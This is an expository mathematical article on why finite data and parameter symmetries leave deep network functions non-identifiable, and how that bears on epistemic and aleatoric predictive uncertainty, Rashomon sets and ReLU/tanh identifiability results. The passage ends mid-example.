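# Non-identifiability of deep network functions and predictive uncertainty

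## Parameters, functions and predictive uncertainty

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Deep networks, which pass their inputs through many layers, often have far more parameters than the examples can determine. Two networks can therefore match every training example and still disagree on a new input. Someone who has only the examples cannot know which prediction to trust, and this ignorance is one part of the uncertainty in a prediction. The other part is randomness in the outcome itself.

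The disagreement occurs in working systems. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the training domain. They compared this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. They trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data). The networks scored similarly in the training domain but behaved differently on tests outside it.

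### From examples to a function

In supervised learning the examples are pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ of an input and an outcome, such as a scan and a diagnosis. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard account. An unknown probability distribution $P$ generates the pairs. The learner starts with a hypothesis set, meaning the functions that count as candidates before the data come in, and with a loss function $\ell$, which puts a number on the error of a prediction. The goal is a function $h$ with low expected loss over $P$. Since nobody knows $P$, the learner minimises the training loss instead, which is the average loss over the examples:

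$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The function with the lowest training loss may not have the lowest expected loss. Practitioners check for this with held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Held-out data give only an average over the kind of inputs that the source produces. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark, a patient wants to know how reliable the test result is in her own case, and an average does not show this.

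For a network, write $w$ for the full list of parameters and $f_w$ for the input-output rule that the network computes with them, its realised function. The architecture (the number of layers, their widths and so on) fixes a map from parameters to functions, $w \mapsto f_w$. A network with one hidden layer, for instance, can compute

$$f_w(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\max(u_m\cdot x,\,0),$$

where each of the $M$ hidden neurons has a list of input weights $u_m$ and one output weight $v_m$. With 10 input numbers and 100 hidden neurons that already makes 1,100 parameters. The hypothesis set of the network contains every function that some choice of $w$ realises. Training reaches only some of them in practice. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore distinguishes an effective function space, the functions that a network can actually learn with a given optimiser and training procedure.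 The term here will be the effective hypothesis set.

### Identifiability, and three questions about it

Statisticians and economists developed the idea of identifiability long before deep learning. A parameter $\theta$ is identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of the observable data. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) expresses this as a one-to-one map from parameter to distribution, so that $\theta_1 \neq \theta_2$ implies $P_{\theta_1} \neq P_{\theta_2}$. If two values produce the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them. The definition assumes unlimited data because Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, wanted to separate the problems caused by a small sample from those that remain with an infinite one.

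Identification can also be partial. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines the identified set as all the parameter values that the observable distribution cannot distinguish from the true one. A parameter is set identified if this set excludes some possible values. Ordinary identification is the special case in which the set contains only the true value. Suppose 80% of people answer a yes-or-no survey, half of them say yes, and nothing is known about the 20% who don't answer. The share of all people who would say yes is then between 40% and 60%, and surveying more people will not narrow this interval if a fifth of them still don't answer.

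Basse and Bojinov generalise the definition to a relation between "what we know" and "what we are trying to learn". Stating both explicitly is useful for networks, because people use "non-identifiable" for at least three different situations.

*Do the parameters follow from the function?* Suppose that the entire input-output rule is known. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give a tiny network for which this is not enough:

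$$f(x)=\gamma+\delta\,\sigma(\alpha+\beta x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{e^z}{1+e^z}.$$

If $\alpha=\beta=\gamma=0$ and $\delta=1$, the output is $\tfrac12$ for every $x$. The output is the same if $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=0$, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. The function therefore does not determine the parameters, which is called parameter non-identifiability. The parameters of larger networks are also non-identifiable, if only because of symmetries such as renumbering the hidden neurons, which leaves the function unchanged.

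Models with non-identifiable parameters can have an advantage over identifiable ones. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that for smooth models with identifiable parameters, such as logistic regression, there are some data in which the input helps to predict the outcome but the best-fitting model is a constant. Under mild conditions, a network with a linear output layer always does better than a constant on such data.

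A finite data set may not determine the function. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of two thermometer readings, $f_w(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and there is one training example, in which both thermometers read 1 and the outcome is 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, including $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(5,-3)$. If the next readings are 1 and 0, these three candidates predict 1, 2 and 5. They disagree because there is too little data, not because the parameters are redundant. The function determines the weights, since its output is $w_1$ for readings $(1,0)$ and $w_2$ for $(0,1)$. If the outcomes are free of noise, a second example with readings $(1,0)$ determines both weights.

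*Does the function follow from the whole data distribution?* Suppose that the two thermometers hang side by side and always agree, so the second example never arrives. Unlimited data then fix only the sum $w_1+w_2=2$, and all the candidates get perfect scores on held-out data because they agree on every input that can occur. Their predictions differ once one thermometer breaks and the readings no longer match. Lewbel illustrates the general point with a laboratory experiment. Repeating the experiment shows how the outcome depends on temperature, but only at temperatures where it can be run, which may not include a million degrees. The inputs that a distribution can produce form its support, and even infinite data give no direct evidence about the function outside it.

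Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the same distinction for language models, which predict a text piece by piece. They use "functional non-identifiability" for cases where two models fit the training distribution equally well but differ in how they complete a prompt that has zero probability under that distribution. Below, the term also covers functions that agree only on the available sample.

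Only the two questions about the function bear directly on predictions. Two parameter settings that realise the same function give the same output for every input, on or off the support, so a forecast does not depend on which one training found. However, Reizinger and colleagues note that networks with identical outputs may respond differently to fine-tuning (further training on new data), because fine-tuning starts from the parameters.

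### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic when it comes from not knowing which function is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Knowing everything about the coin's bias does not remove the uncertainty about the toss. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty.

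In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty at an input $x$ as the variance of the outcome given that input, $\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)$, under the true distribution, and count all other uncertainty as epistemic. On this view, a person who knew the true probabilities of all outcomes at $x$ would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if several outcomes were possible. *JUCAL* (2026) also states this consequence.

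The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. A die roll is random to someone who records nothing about the throw, but Gruber and colleagues observe that it would become deterministic if the die's starting position and every rotation were measured. Similarly, two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added to the data set, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty. According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, epistemic uncertainty tends to rise with the added measurement, because a function of more inputs takes more data to fit.

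Epistemic uncertainty has two sources. The hypothesis set may not contain the true function, which is called misspecification, or it may contain good candidates that the data are too few to single out. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that deep networks are flexible enough to make misspecification negligible, but that uncertainty among candidates tends to be high, especially when data are sparse. Gruber and colleagues reject the claim about misspecification because flexibility helps only if the inputs include every relevant feature and contain no measurement error, and in many applications they do not. Neither side disputes that uncertainty among candidates tends to be high, and non-identifiability relates to this uncertainty.

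### The variance decomposition

A standard formula splits the uncertainty of a forecast into the two kinds. Give each candidate $w$ a weight that reflects how credible it is after the data $D$ are in; in Bayesian statistics these weights are the posterior. Let $f_w(x)$ be the average outcome that candidate $w$ predicts at $x$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\big(f_w(x)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

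The total variance is the average outcome variance within candidates plus the variance of predictions between candidates. The equation is the law of total variance from elementary probability. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) apply the two labels to its terms in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*.

For example, two equally weighted candidates might predict 2 and 4, each with an outcome variance of 1 around its prediction. The average variance within candidates is then 1. Each prediction lies 1 away from the overall mean of 3, so the variance between candidates is also 1. The total variance is 2, and the half that comes from the difference between candidates is epistemic. If new data rule out the candidate that predicts 4, the total drops to 1, all of it due to chance.

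The result depends on the weights and the list of candidates, even when the observations stay the same. With weights of three quarters and one quarter, the epistemic part falls from 1 to 0.75. Adding a third candidate that predicts 6, with equal weights for all three, instead raises it from 1 to about 2.67.

Parameter differences that leave the function unchanged contribute nothing to the epistemic term. For example, the network $f_w(x)=w_2w_1x$ multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If the data have fixed the product of the weights at 4, the settings $(1,4)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,1)$ are equally good. Across these three settings, the first weight has a variance of about 1.56, while the predictions have a variance of zero. More generally, Rügamer (2026) states in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that if the posterior concentrates, as data accumulate, on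 parameter settings that all produce the same function, the variance between predictions vanishes, though the variance of the parameters may stay positive or even diverge.

Rügamer nevertheless counts the leftover parameter variance as epistemic uncertainty, and concludes that epistemic uncertainty does not always disappear with more data. That is partly a choice of definition. Predictive uncertainty depends on the spread of functions, so in this example the leftover variance reflects real ignorance about individual weights but adds no uncertainty to forecasts of $y$. Usage in the field makes parameter and predictive uncertainty easy to confuse. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the habits of physicists and machine-learning researchers, notes that machine-learning researchers usually tie epistemic uncertainty to the parameters after training.

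Variance is also a coarse summary. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that the decomposition is exact but uses only second moments. Suppose one candidate gives probability one half each to the outcomes 2 and 4, and another gives probability three quarters to 3 and one eighth each to 1 and 5. Both have mean 3 and variance 1, so the epistemic term is zero. Yet the candidates have no possible outcomes in common, so a single observation would show which one is right.

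Entropy, which measures how spread out a whole distribution is, does reflect the difference. Depeweg and colleagues give a parallel formula in which the total entropy of the forecast equals the average entropy within candidates plus the mutual information between outcome and parameters. This mutual information is the amount of information that one observed outcome is expected to provide about which candidate is right. For the two candidates above, with equal weights, it is exactly one bit.

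The entropy version was tested on 750 simulated points in three clusters, with noise that varied by location. The epistemic part was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where new data would help most. Total uncertainty did not identify the gaps.

Neither formula is correct in general. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives the measure from the decision at hand. Variance follows if the penalty is the squared error, and entropy follows if the forecaster reports probabilities and is scored with a logarithmic penalty. The paper's more serious objection is to reading either split as separating uncertainty that more data will remove from uncertainty that it will not. With finite data, both terms are estimates computed from the candidates themselves, and they can be far off. In simulations with very simple models, exact Bayesian updating and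 a guarantee of eventually reaching the truth, the estimated reduction in uncertainty was still inaccurate when observations were few. Deep networks have no such guarantee. In the two-candidate example, if the true mean is 7 and the true outcome variance is 3, the variance formula still gives 1 for chance and 1 for ignorance.

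## Why finite data leave many functions open

### A quadratic through two points

The problem appears in school algebra, without any network. Let the hypothesis set contain every quadratic,

$$f(x)=w_0+w_1x+w_2x^2,$$

and let the training data be two noise-free points, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The point $(0,0)$ forces $w_0=0$. The point $(1,1)$ then forces $w_1+w_2=1$, so $w_1=1-w_2$. Substituting both gives

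$$f(x)=x+w_2\,(x^2-x).$$

These curves form the version space, the members of the hypothesis set that fit the data. The bracket is zero at both training inputs, so changing $w_2$ moves the curve everywhere except at those inputs. At $x=2$ the prediction is $2+2w_2$. The straight line ($w_2=0$) predicts 2, the parabola $x^2$ ($w_2=1$) predicts 4, and the curve with $w_2=-6$ predicts $-10$. For any number $t$, setting $w_2=(t-2)/2$ gives a curve that fits both data points and passes through $(2,t)$.

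In principle, the data don't determine predictions between the data points either. At $x=\tfrac12$ the prediction is $\tfrac12-\tfrac14w_2$, which can take any value as $w_2$ varies, though it changes only an eighth as fast as the prediction at $x=2$.

Quadratics with different coefficients are different functions, so this ambiguity does not come from redundant parameters. A third point at any new input would determine $w_2$. For example, $(2,4)$ gives $w_2=1$. Measuring again at 0 and 1 would not determine it. Allowing only straight lines would also leave a single fit, but because of the modeller's choice rather than the data. Allowing cubics would leave two free numbers, $a$ and $b$, in the fits $x+(x^2-x)(a+bx)$.

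The method in each case is to take one function that fits the data and add another that is zero at every training input. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, treat it as trivial that many classifiers fit any given data perfectly and differ on unseen inputs, and they give this as the reason a learner has to start from a restricted hypothesis set. A network's architecture is such a restriction, but it usually still allows many functions built this way.

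### Bumps between the data points

The hidden neurons of many networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute $\operatorname{relu}(z)=\max(z,0)$. Three of them make a bump:

$$B(x)=\operatorname{relu}(x-m+h)-2\operatorname{relu}(x-m)+\operatorname{relu}(x-m-h).$$

All three terms of $B$ are zero up to $x=m-h$. From there $\operatorname{relu}(x-m+h)$ rises with slope 1 and reaches height $h$ at $x=m$. The middle term then adds slope $-2$, so $B$ falls with slope $-1$ and returns to zero at $x=m+h$. Beyond that point the last term adds slope 1, the slopes cancel, and $B$ stays at zero.

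If no training input lies strictly between $m-h$ and $m+h$, then $B$ is zero at every training input. Adding any multiple $cB$ to a function $f$ that fits the data therefore changes the prediction at $m$ by $ch$ without changing the fit. For example, the single unit $\operatorname{relu}(x)$ fits the two data points above and predicts 0.5 at $x=0.5$. Adding a bump $cB$ with $m=0.5$ and $h=0.25$ keeps the training loss at zero but changes that prediction to 1.5 for $c=4$, $-0.5$ for $c=-4$, and 1000.5 for $c=4000$.

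Bumps on separate intervals don't interfere with each other, so $K$ of them, made from $3K$ units, set the predictions at $K$ new inputs independently. If a network has enough spare units, knowing its value at one new input may therefore give no information about its value at another. The quadratic is more constrained, because its value at 2 determines its value everywhere else.

Beyond the last data point a single unit is enough. The function $\operatorname{relu}(x)+c\operatorname{relu}(x-1)$ fits both points and predicts $2+c$ at $x=2$.

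The construction also works for inputs with many coordinates. For almost any direction $a$, the value of $a\cdot x$ at the new input differs from its value at every training input. Applying a narrow enough bump to $a\cdot x$ then gives a ridge that passes through the new input and is zero at every training input. *Deep lifts* (2026) uses a similar device in a proof, where functions of one input coordinate correct a network's output at chosen training points and are zero at all the others.

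Adding a bump requires spare hidden units. If a network uses all of its hidden units to fit the data, the argument applies to the same network made three units wider.

### Counting the exact fits

Each training target gives one equation for the parameters. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) gives the usual intuition that solving $n$ equations generally takes at least $n$ free parameters. Any parameters beyond $n$ should then stay free. The quadratic has three parameters and two equations, so one parameter stays free. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) consider a linear function of $D$ inputs with a single training example, and the solutions form a flat set of dimension $D-1$.

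Networks are not linear in their parameters, so the intuition needs a theorem. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved one. For a network with $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples, each with one numerical target, the parameter settings that fit exactly generically form a smooth set of dimension

$$d-n.$$

The proof collects the $n$ errors $f_w(x_i)-y_i$ into one map from parameters to lists of errors. An exact fit is a parameter setting where every error is zero. Suppose that at every exact fit, small parameter changes can move the $n$ errors independently. Then each equation $f_w(x_i)=y_i$ lowers the dimension of the set of exact fits by exactly one.

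The theorem requires more parameters than examples, distinct training inputs, and an output that depends smoothly on the parameters, which usually means a smooth activation function. "Generically" means that the result may hold only after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. For example, if the network $f_w(x)=w_2w_1x$ has one training example, $x=1$ with target 0, the exact fits satisfy $w_1w_2=0$. They form two crossing lines, a set that is not smooth where the lines cross. If the target is 0.01 instead, the exact fits form a smooth hyperbola. Sard's theorem, a standard result in analysis, guarantees that such a change always exists.

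The set of exact fits may also be empty, because having many parameters does not guarantee that an exact fit exists. Cooper shows separately that exact fits exist if the last hidden layer has at least $n$ units and the activation is a smoothed relative of the ReLU. When each example has $b$ target numbers instead of one, the set has dimension $d-bn$, as Cooper (2020) restates in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*.

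The theorem does not cover the ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) found a counterpart for ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*. They divided the parameter space into regions according to which hidden units are active at which training inputs. If the number of hidden units is of order $n\log n$, with enough positive and negative output weights, most of the regions that can occur contain a flat set of exact fits whose dimension is $n$ less than the region's.

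A network with 2,352 inputs (a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels), 512 hidden units and ten outputs has 1,209,866 parameters. Fitting ten numerical targets on each of 50,000 images imposes 500,000 equations on those parameters. If the activation is smooth and exact fits exist, they generically form a set of dimension 709,866. Classification constrains the parameters even less, because a correct label only requires the right output to be larger than the others. This is an inequality, so when every label is correct, any small enough change to the parameters keeps them all correct.

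Cooper's count applies to parameters, so it does not establish that predictions differ. For example, if the data fix the product $w_2w_1$ in $f_w(x)=w_2w_1x$ at 4, the exact fits form a curve of dimension $2-1=1$, but they all compute $4x$. Counting functions would require replacing $d$ with the functional dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes alter the realised function.

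The bump proves that real disagreement exists. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, reached the same conclusion with a different construction. Without relying on the known symmetries, they built 1,000 settings for the inner weights of a two-layer ReLU network, all designed to give the same training error, and found that the settings led to distinct predictions at new inputs. One of their methods uses the fact that a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so changing the input to a ReLU from one negative value to another does not affect the training error.

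### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested what was still an open question: whether standard networks, trained in the standard way, had this much freedom in practice. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained several image classifiers with the same settings as for the true labels. The new labels had no relation to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorizing the label of each image.

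The networks fitted them. The table gives percentage accuracies for training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropped copies of the images. With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Random labels: training | Random labels: test | True labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
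| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted pure noise in place of the images. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, although Zhang and colleagues had not tuned anything for them. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), it still reached 91.18%. One exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

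Nobody could test all $10^{50000}$ labellings, but fitting a few random ones is strong evidence that a network can fit more than a tiny share of them. If it could fit only a tiny share, a random labelling would almost certainly fall outside that share.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+p$ weights can fit any targets on any $n$ distinct inputs with $p$ coordinates. The proof projects the inputs onto a line, where they become distinct numbers $x_1<\dots<x_n$, and gives each number a hidden unit that switches on just below it. At $x_1$ only one unit is active, so its output weight can be chosen to match the target $y_1$. Each later input activates one new unit, whose output weight can be chosen to make up the remaining difference.

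For the inputs 0, 1 and 2, with units that switch on at $-0.5$, 0.5 and 1.5, the targets $0,1,t$ lead to

$$f(x)=2\operatorname{relu}(x-0.5)+2(t-3)\operatorname{relu}(x-1.5),$$

where the unit at $-0.5$ has received weight zero. This network passes through the two data points of the quadratic example and predicts any desired $t$ at 2.

Later work has greatly reduced the required size. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, review and extend constructions that pack many labels into the binary digits of a few weights. If the inputs are not too close together and the labels come from a finite list that is not too long, a deep network needs only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to fit any labelling of $N$ points. Arbitrary real-valued targets still require a number of parameters proportional to $N$.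 So having fewer parameters than labels does not guarantee that the labels determine the function, at least for deep networks with very precise weights. Such constructions are less developed for convolutional networks, which dominate image recognition. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) identifies only one earlier result for these networks, and the random-label experiments remain important evidence for them.

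### From fitting anything to predicting anything

If a network can fit any labelling of $n+m$ inputs, it can fit the true labels of $n$ of them together with any labels for the other $m$. Given only the $n$ true labels, the version space therefore contains a function for every possible labelling of the other $m$ inputs. With two classes and $m=10$, there are 1,024 possible sets of predictions, all from functions that fit the $n$ labels perfectly. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, there are $10^{10000}$.

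In learning theory, a hypothesis set *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a function for every labelling of them. The argument works only if the network can shatter all $n+m$ inputs, so it fails when $n+m$ is too large.

Zhang and colleagues came close to demonstrating the argument in another series of runs, in which they randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels. At every level of corruption, the networks fitted the training set perfectly, matching the true labels on the untouched images and the random labels on the rest. If the corrupted images had been unlabelled test images, the same network would have fitted the training data perfectly but made worthless predictions on the test images.

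This describes only which functions the hypothesis set contains. It does not imply that training returns one of the bad ones, or that all labellings deserve equal weight. The small Inception network classified 85.75% of the test images correctly after training on true labels, so training does not pick a fit at random. In linear models, for instance, gradient descent from zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. The rejected functions fit the labels equally well, so the choice must come from the architecture, the training procedure, or some other assumption about which functions are plausible.

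### Functions that fit almost as well

One possible objection is that this argument relies on exact fits, which good practice often avoids. An exact fit to noisy labels reproduces the noise, and weight decay and early stopping can keep the training loss above zero. The functions people use in practice may therefore be less arbitrary.

Leo Breiman (2001) had described the same problem for models that fit imperfectly. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four people give very different accounts of one incident. His simplest example was linear regression in which the analyst keeps five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest but imply that different variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing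 only the initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

To make this precise, allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the training loss of $f$ and $\hat f$ a function with the lowest training loss in the hypothesis set $\mathcal F$. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

$$\hat R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\varepsilon\}.$$

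If exact fits exist, setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives exactly those functions. Raising $\varepsilon$ can only add functions, so accepting imperfect fits makes non-identifiability worse unless something else narrows the choice.

Allowing some training error can leave a prediction undetermined even when an exact fit would determine it. Only one straight line passes through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and it predicts 2 at $x=2$. A line through $(0,r_0)$ and $(1,1+r_1)$ instead predicts $2-r_0+2r_1$. If the mean squared error can be at most 0.001, then $r_0^2+r_1^2\le0.002$, and the prediction ranges from 1.9 to 2.1. For quadratics, the prediction also includes the free term $2w_2$, so its range is still infinite.

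Regularisation narrows the choice of functions by changing which one counts as best. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) applies the tolerance to the whole objective, which is the training loss plus a penalty. Adding a penalty $\lambda w_2^2$ to the quadratic example makes the straight line the best function, with an objective of zero. The exact fits whose objective is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum have $|w_2|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon/\lambda}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, their predictions at 2 run from 1.8 to 2.2 when $\lambda=1$, and from 0 to 4 when $\lambda=0.01$. Allowing inexact fits widens the first range to between about 1.63 and 2.37, and the second only slightly. The data are the same in both cases, so the narrower range reflects a stronger preference for low curvature rather than more evidence, and is only as trustworthy as that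 preference.

Many functions can fit finite data even without noise, as the two noise-free points in the quadratic example show. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world causes the Rashomon effect, and that problems without noise may show it less. That may well hold for the simple, interpretable models that much of this literature studies, but noise cannot be the whole explanation for flexible models. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, predicts a stronger effect in model families with many degrees of freedom, such as overparameterised networks.

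The size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to predictive uncertainty. A set can hold many nearly identical functions or a few that disagree badly. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found that networks in larger sets did not necessarily disagree more. Size also depends on the measure chosen. Semenova and colleagues use volume, which can depend on prior weights for the functions.

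Held-out data rule out many bad candidates, so D'Amour and colleagues define their set of near-optimal predictors by expected loss on the training distribution instead of training loss. A predictor with low expected loss can still make large errors on some inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and add a triangular bump of height 1, covering 1% of the inputs, to the function with the lowest expected squared error. The expected squared error rises by about 0.0033, so with a tolerance of 0.005 the altered function still counts as near-optimal, even though its prediction at the centre of the bump is off by 1.

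## When a function determines its parameters

A finite data set is usually consistent with many functions. Even someone who knew a network's output at every possible input could not fully determine its weights and biases, because some changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged. Since the 1990s, mathematicians have asked whether a few simple symmetries account for all of this ambiguity.

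### The symmetries of three neurons

Take a network with one input and three hidden neurons:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{m=1}^{3}v_m\,\sigma(u_mx+b_m).$$

The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so reordering the neurons doesn't change the function if each one keeps its own weights. Three neurons can be ordered in $3\times2\times1=6$ ways.

If $\sigma$ is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from $-1$ to 1, then $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, so reversing the signs of $u_m$, $b_m$ and $v_m$ together leaves the network's function unchanged. The signs can be reversed independently for each neuron, which gives $2^3=8$ patterns of signs. Combined with the 6 reorderings, these give 48 equivalent settings if the neurons are distinct and none is idle.

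A ReLU neuron has a scaling symmetry instead, because $\operatorname{relu}(\lambda z)=\lambda\operatorname{relu}(z)$ for every positive $\lambda$. Multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by $\lambda$ and dividing the outgoing weight by $\lambda$ leaves the output unchanged. For example, $2\operatorname{relu}(3x-6)$, $6\operatorname{relu}(x-2)$ and $0.6\operatorname{relu}(10x-20)$ are the same function. Each neuron can be rescaled independently, so the equivalent settings of three ReLU neurons form a three-dimensional continuum.

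The neurons in a layer of 512 can be ordered in more than $10^{1166}$ ways, and every order gives the same predictions.

### Networks with S-shaped activations

Redundant neurons create further ambiguity. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 2 and 3 give the same function as 1 and 4.

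Héctor Sussmann (1992) proved that tanh networks with one hidden layer have no other ambiguity. If no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function, the function determines the parameters up to reordering and sign flips. To see why, suppose that two such networks agree everywhere, and subtract one from the other:

$$\sum_m v_m\tanh(u_mx+b_m)-\sum_m v'_m\tanh(u'_mx+b'_m)=c'-c.$$

Tanh curves with different weights and biases are linearly independent of each other and of constants, unless one is the mirror image of another. The terms on the left can therefore cancel only in pairs, so every neuron in one network must match a neuron in the other with the same parameters up to sign.

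Věra Kůrková and Paul Kainen (1994) studied more generally which parameter settings of a feedforward network are equivalent, and the role of redundant neurons. For tanh networks with many layers, Charles Fefferman (1994) showed that the function determines even the number of layers and their widths, if the network meets certain "genericity conditions", which exclude special architectures and parameter values.

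Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, traced the ambiguity to the activation function itself. They define an affine symmetry of an activation $\rho$ as an identity

$$\sum_s\alpha_s\,\rho(\beta_st+\gamma_s)=\zeta\quad\text{for all }t,$$

with finitely many terms and none to spare. For tanh, $\tanh(t)+\tanh(-t)=0$ is such an identity, and it produces the sign flips. Other activations have stranger ones. The clipped ReLU, $\rho_c(t)=\min\{1,\max\{0,t\}\}$, satisfies

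$$\rho_c(t)=\tfrac12\rho_c(2t)+\tfrac12\rho_c(2t-1),$$

so two neurons can replace one, four can replace two, and so on without end. A function computed with this activation does not determine even the size of the network.

Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that rewriting a network with these identities produces every network that computes the same function, unless some network with no internal symmetries outputs zero everywhere. They show that no such network exists for a class of activations that includes tanh. This result settled a problem that Fefferman had left open. It holds for any depth and any pattern of connections, as long as every neuron leads to an output.

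Their definition excludes the most important identity for ReLU networks, $\operatorname{relu}(t)-\operatorname{relu}(-t)=t$, because the right-hand side is not constant, so ReLU networks need a different method.

### How bends reveal ReLU neurons

The graph of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces that meet at bends. With one input, the neuron $v\operatorname{relu}(ux+b)$ bends the graph at $x=-b/u$ and changes its slope there by $v|u|$. Each bend therefore gives the neuron's position and strength, which scaling doesn't change.

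A bend does not show on which side the neuron is active. The slopes elsewhere usually settle this, but Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give an example in which they do not:

$$\operatorname{relu}(-x)+\operatorname{relu}(x-1)=\operatorname{relu}(x)+\operatorname{relu}(1-x)-1.$$

Both sides fall to zero at $x=0$, stay there until $x=1$ and then rise. The neurons on the right bend at the same two points as those on the left but are active on the opposite side of each point, and neither scaling nor reordering turns one network into the other.

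The reason is that $\operatorname{relu}(z)=z+\operatorname{relu}(-z)$. Reversing the signs of $u_m$ and $b_m$ for a group of neurons therefore changes the function by the sum of $v_m(u_mx+b_m)$ over the group. If $\sum v_mu_m=0$, this change is a constant, which the output bias can absorb. In the example, $\sum v_mu_m=-1+1=0$.

Stock and Gribonval found the exact conditions for networks with one hidden layer. They call two neurons twins if the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple of the other's. The function's values on some bounded set of inputs determine the parameters, up to scaling and reordering, if and only if the network has no twins and no group of neurons whose weights cancel as above.

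Whether a function determines its parameters can depend on whether the set of inputs is bounded. Stock and Gribonval show that for $|x|=\operatorname{relu}(x)+\operatorname{relu}(-x)$, which has twins, the values on the whole line determine the parameters, but the values on a bounded set never do. For instance, $2\operatorname{relu}(x)+\operatorname{relu}(10-x)-10$ agrees with $|x|$ at every input up to 10, but at $x=20$ it gives 30 instead of 20.

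With two inputs, the bends of a first-layer neuron lie along a straight line. A neuron in the second layer bends the function along a path that turns wherever it crosses one of these lines. Take

$$f(x)=\operatorname{relu}\big(\operatorname{relu}(x_1)+\operatorname{relu}(x_2)-1\big).$$

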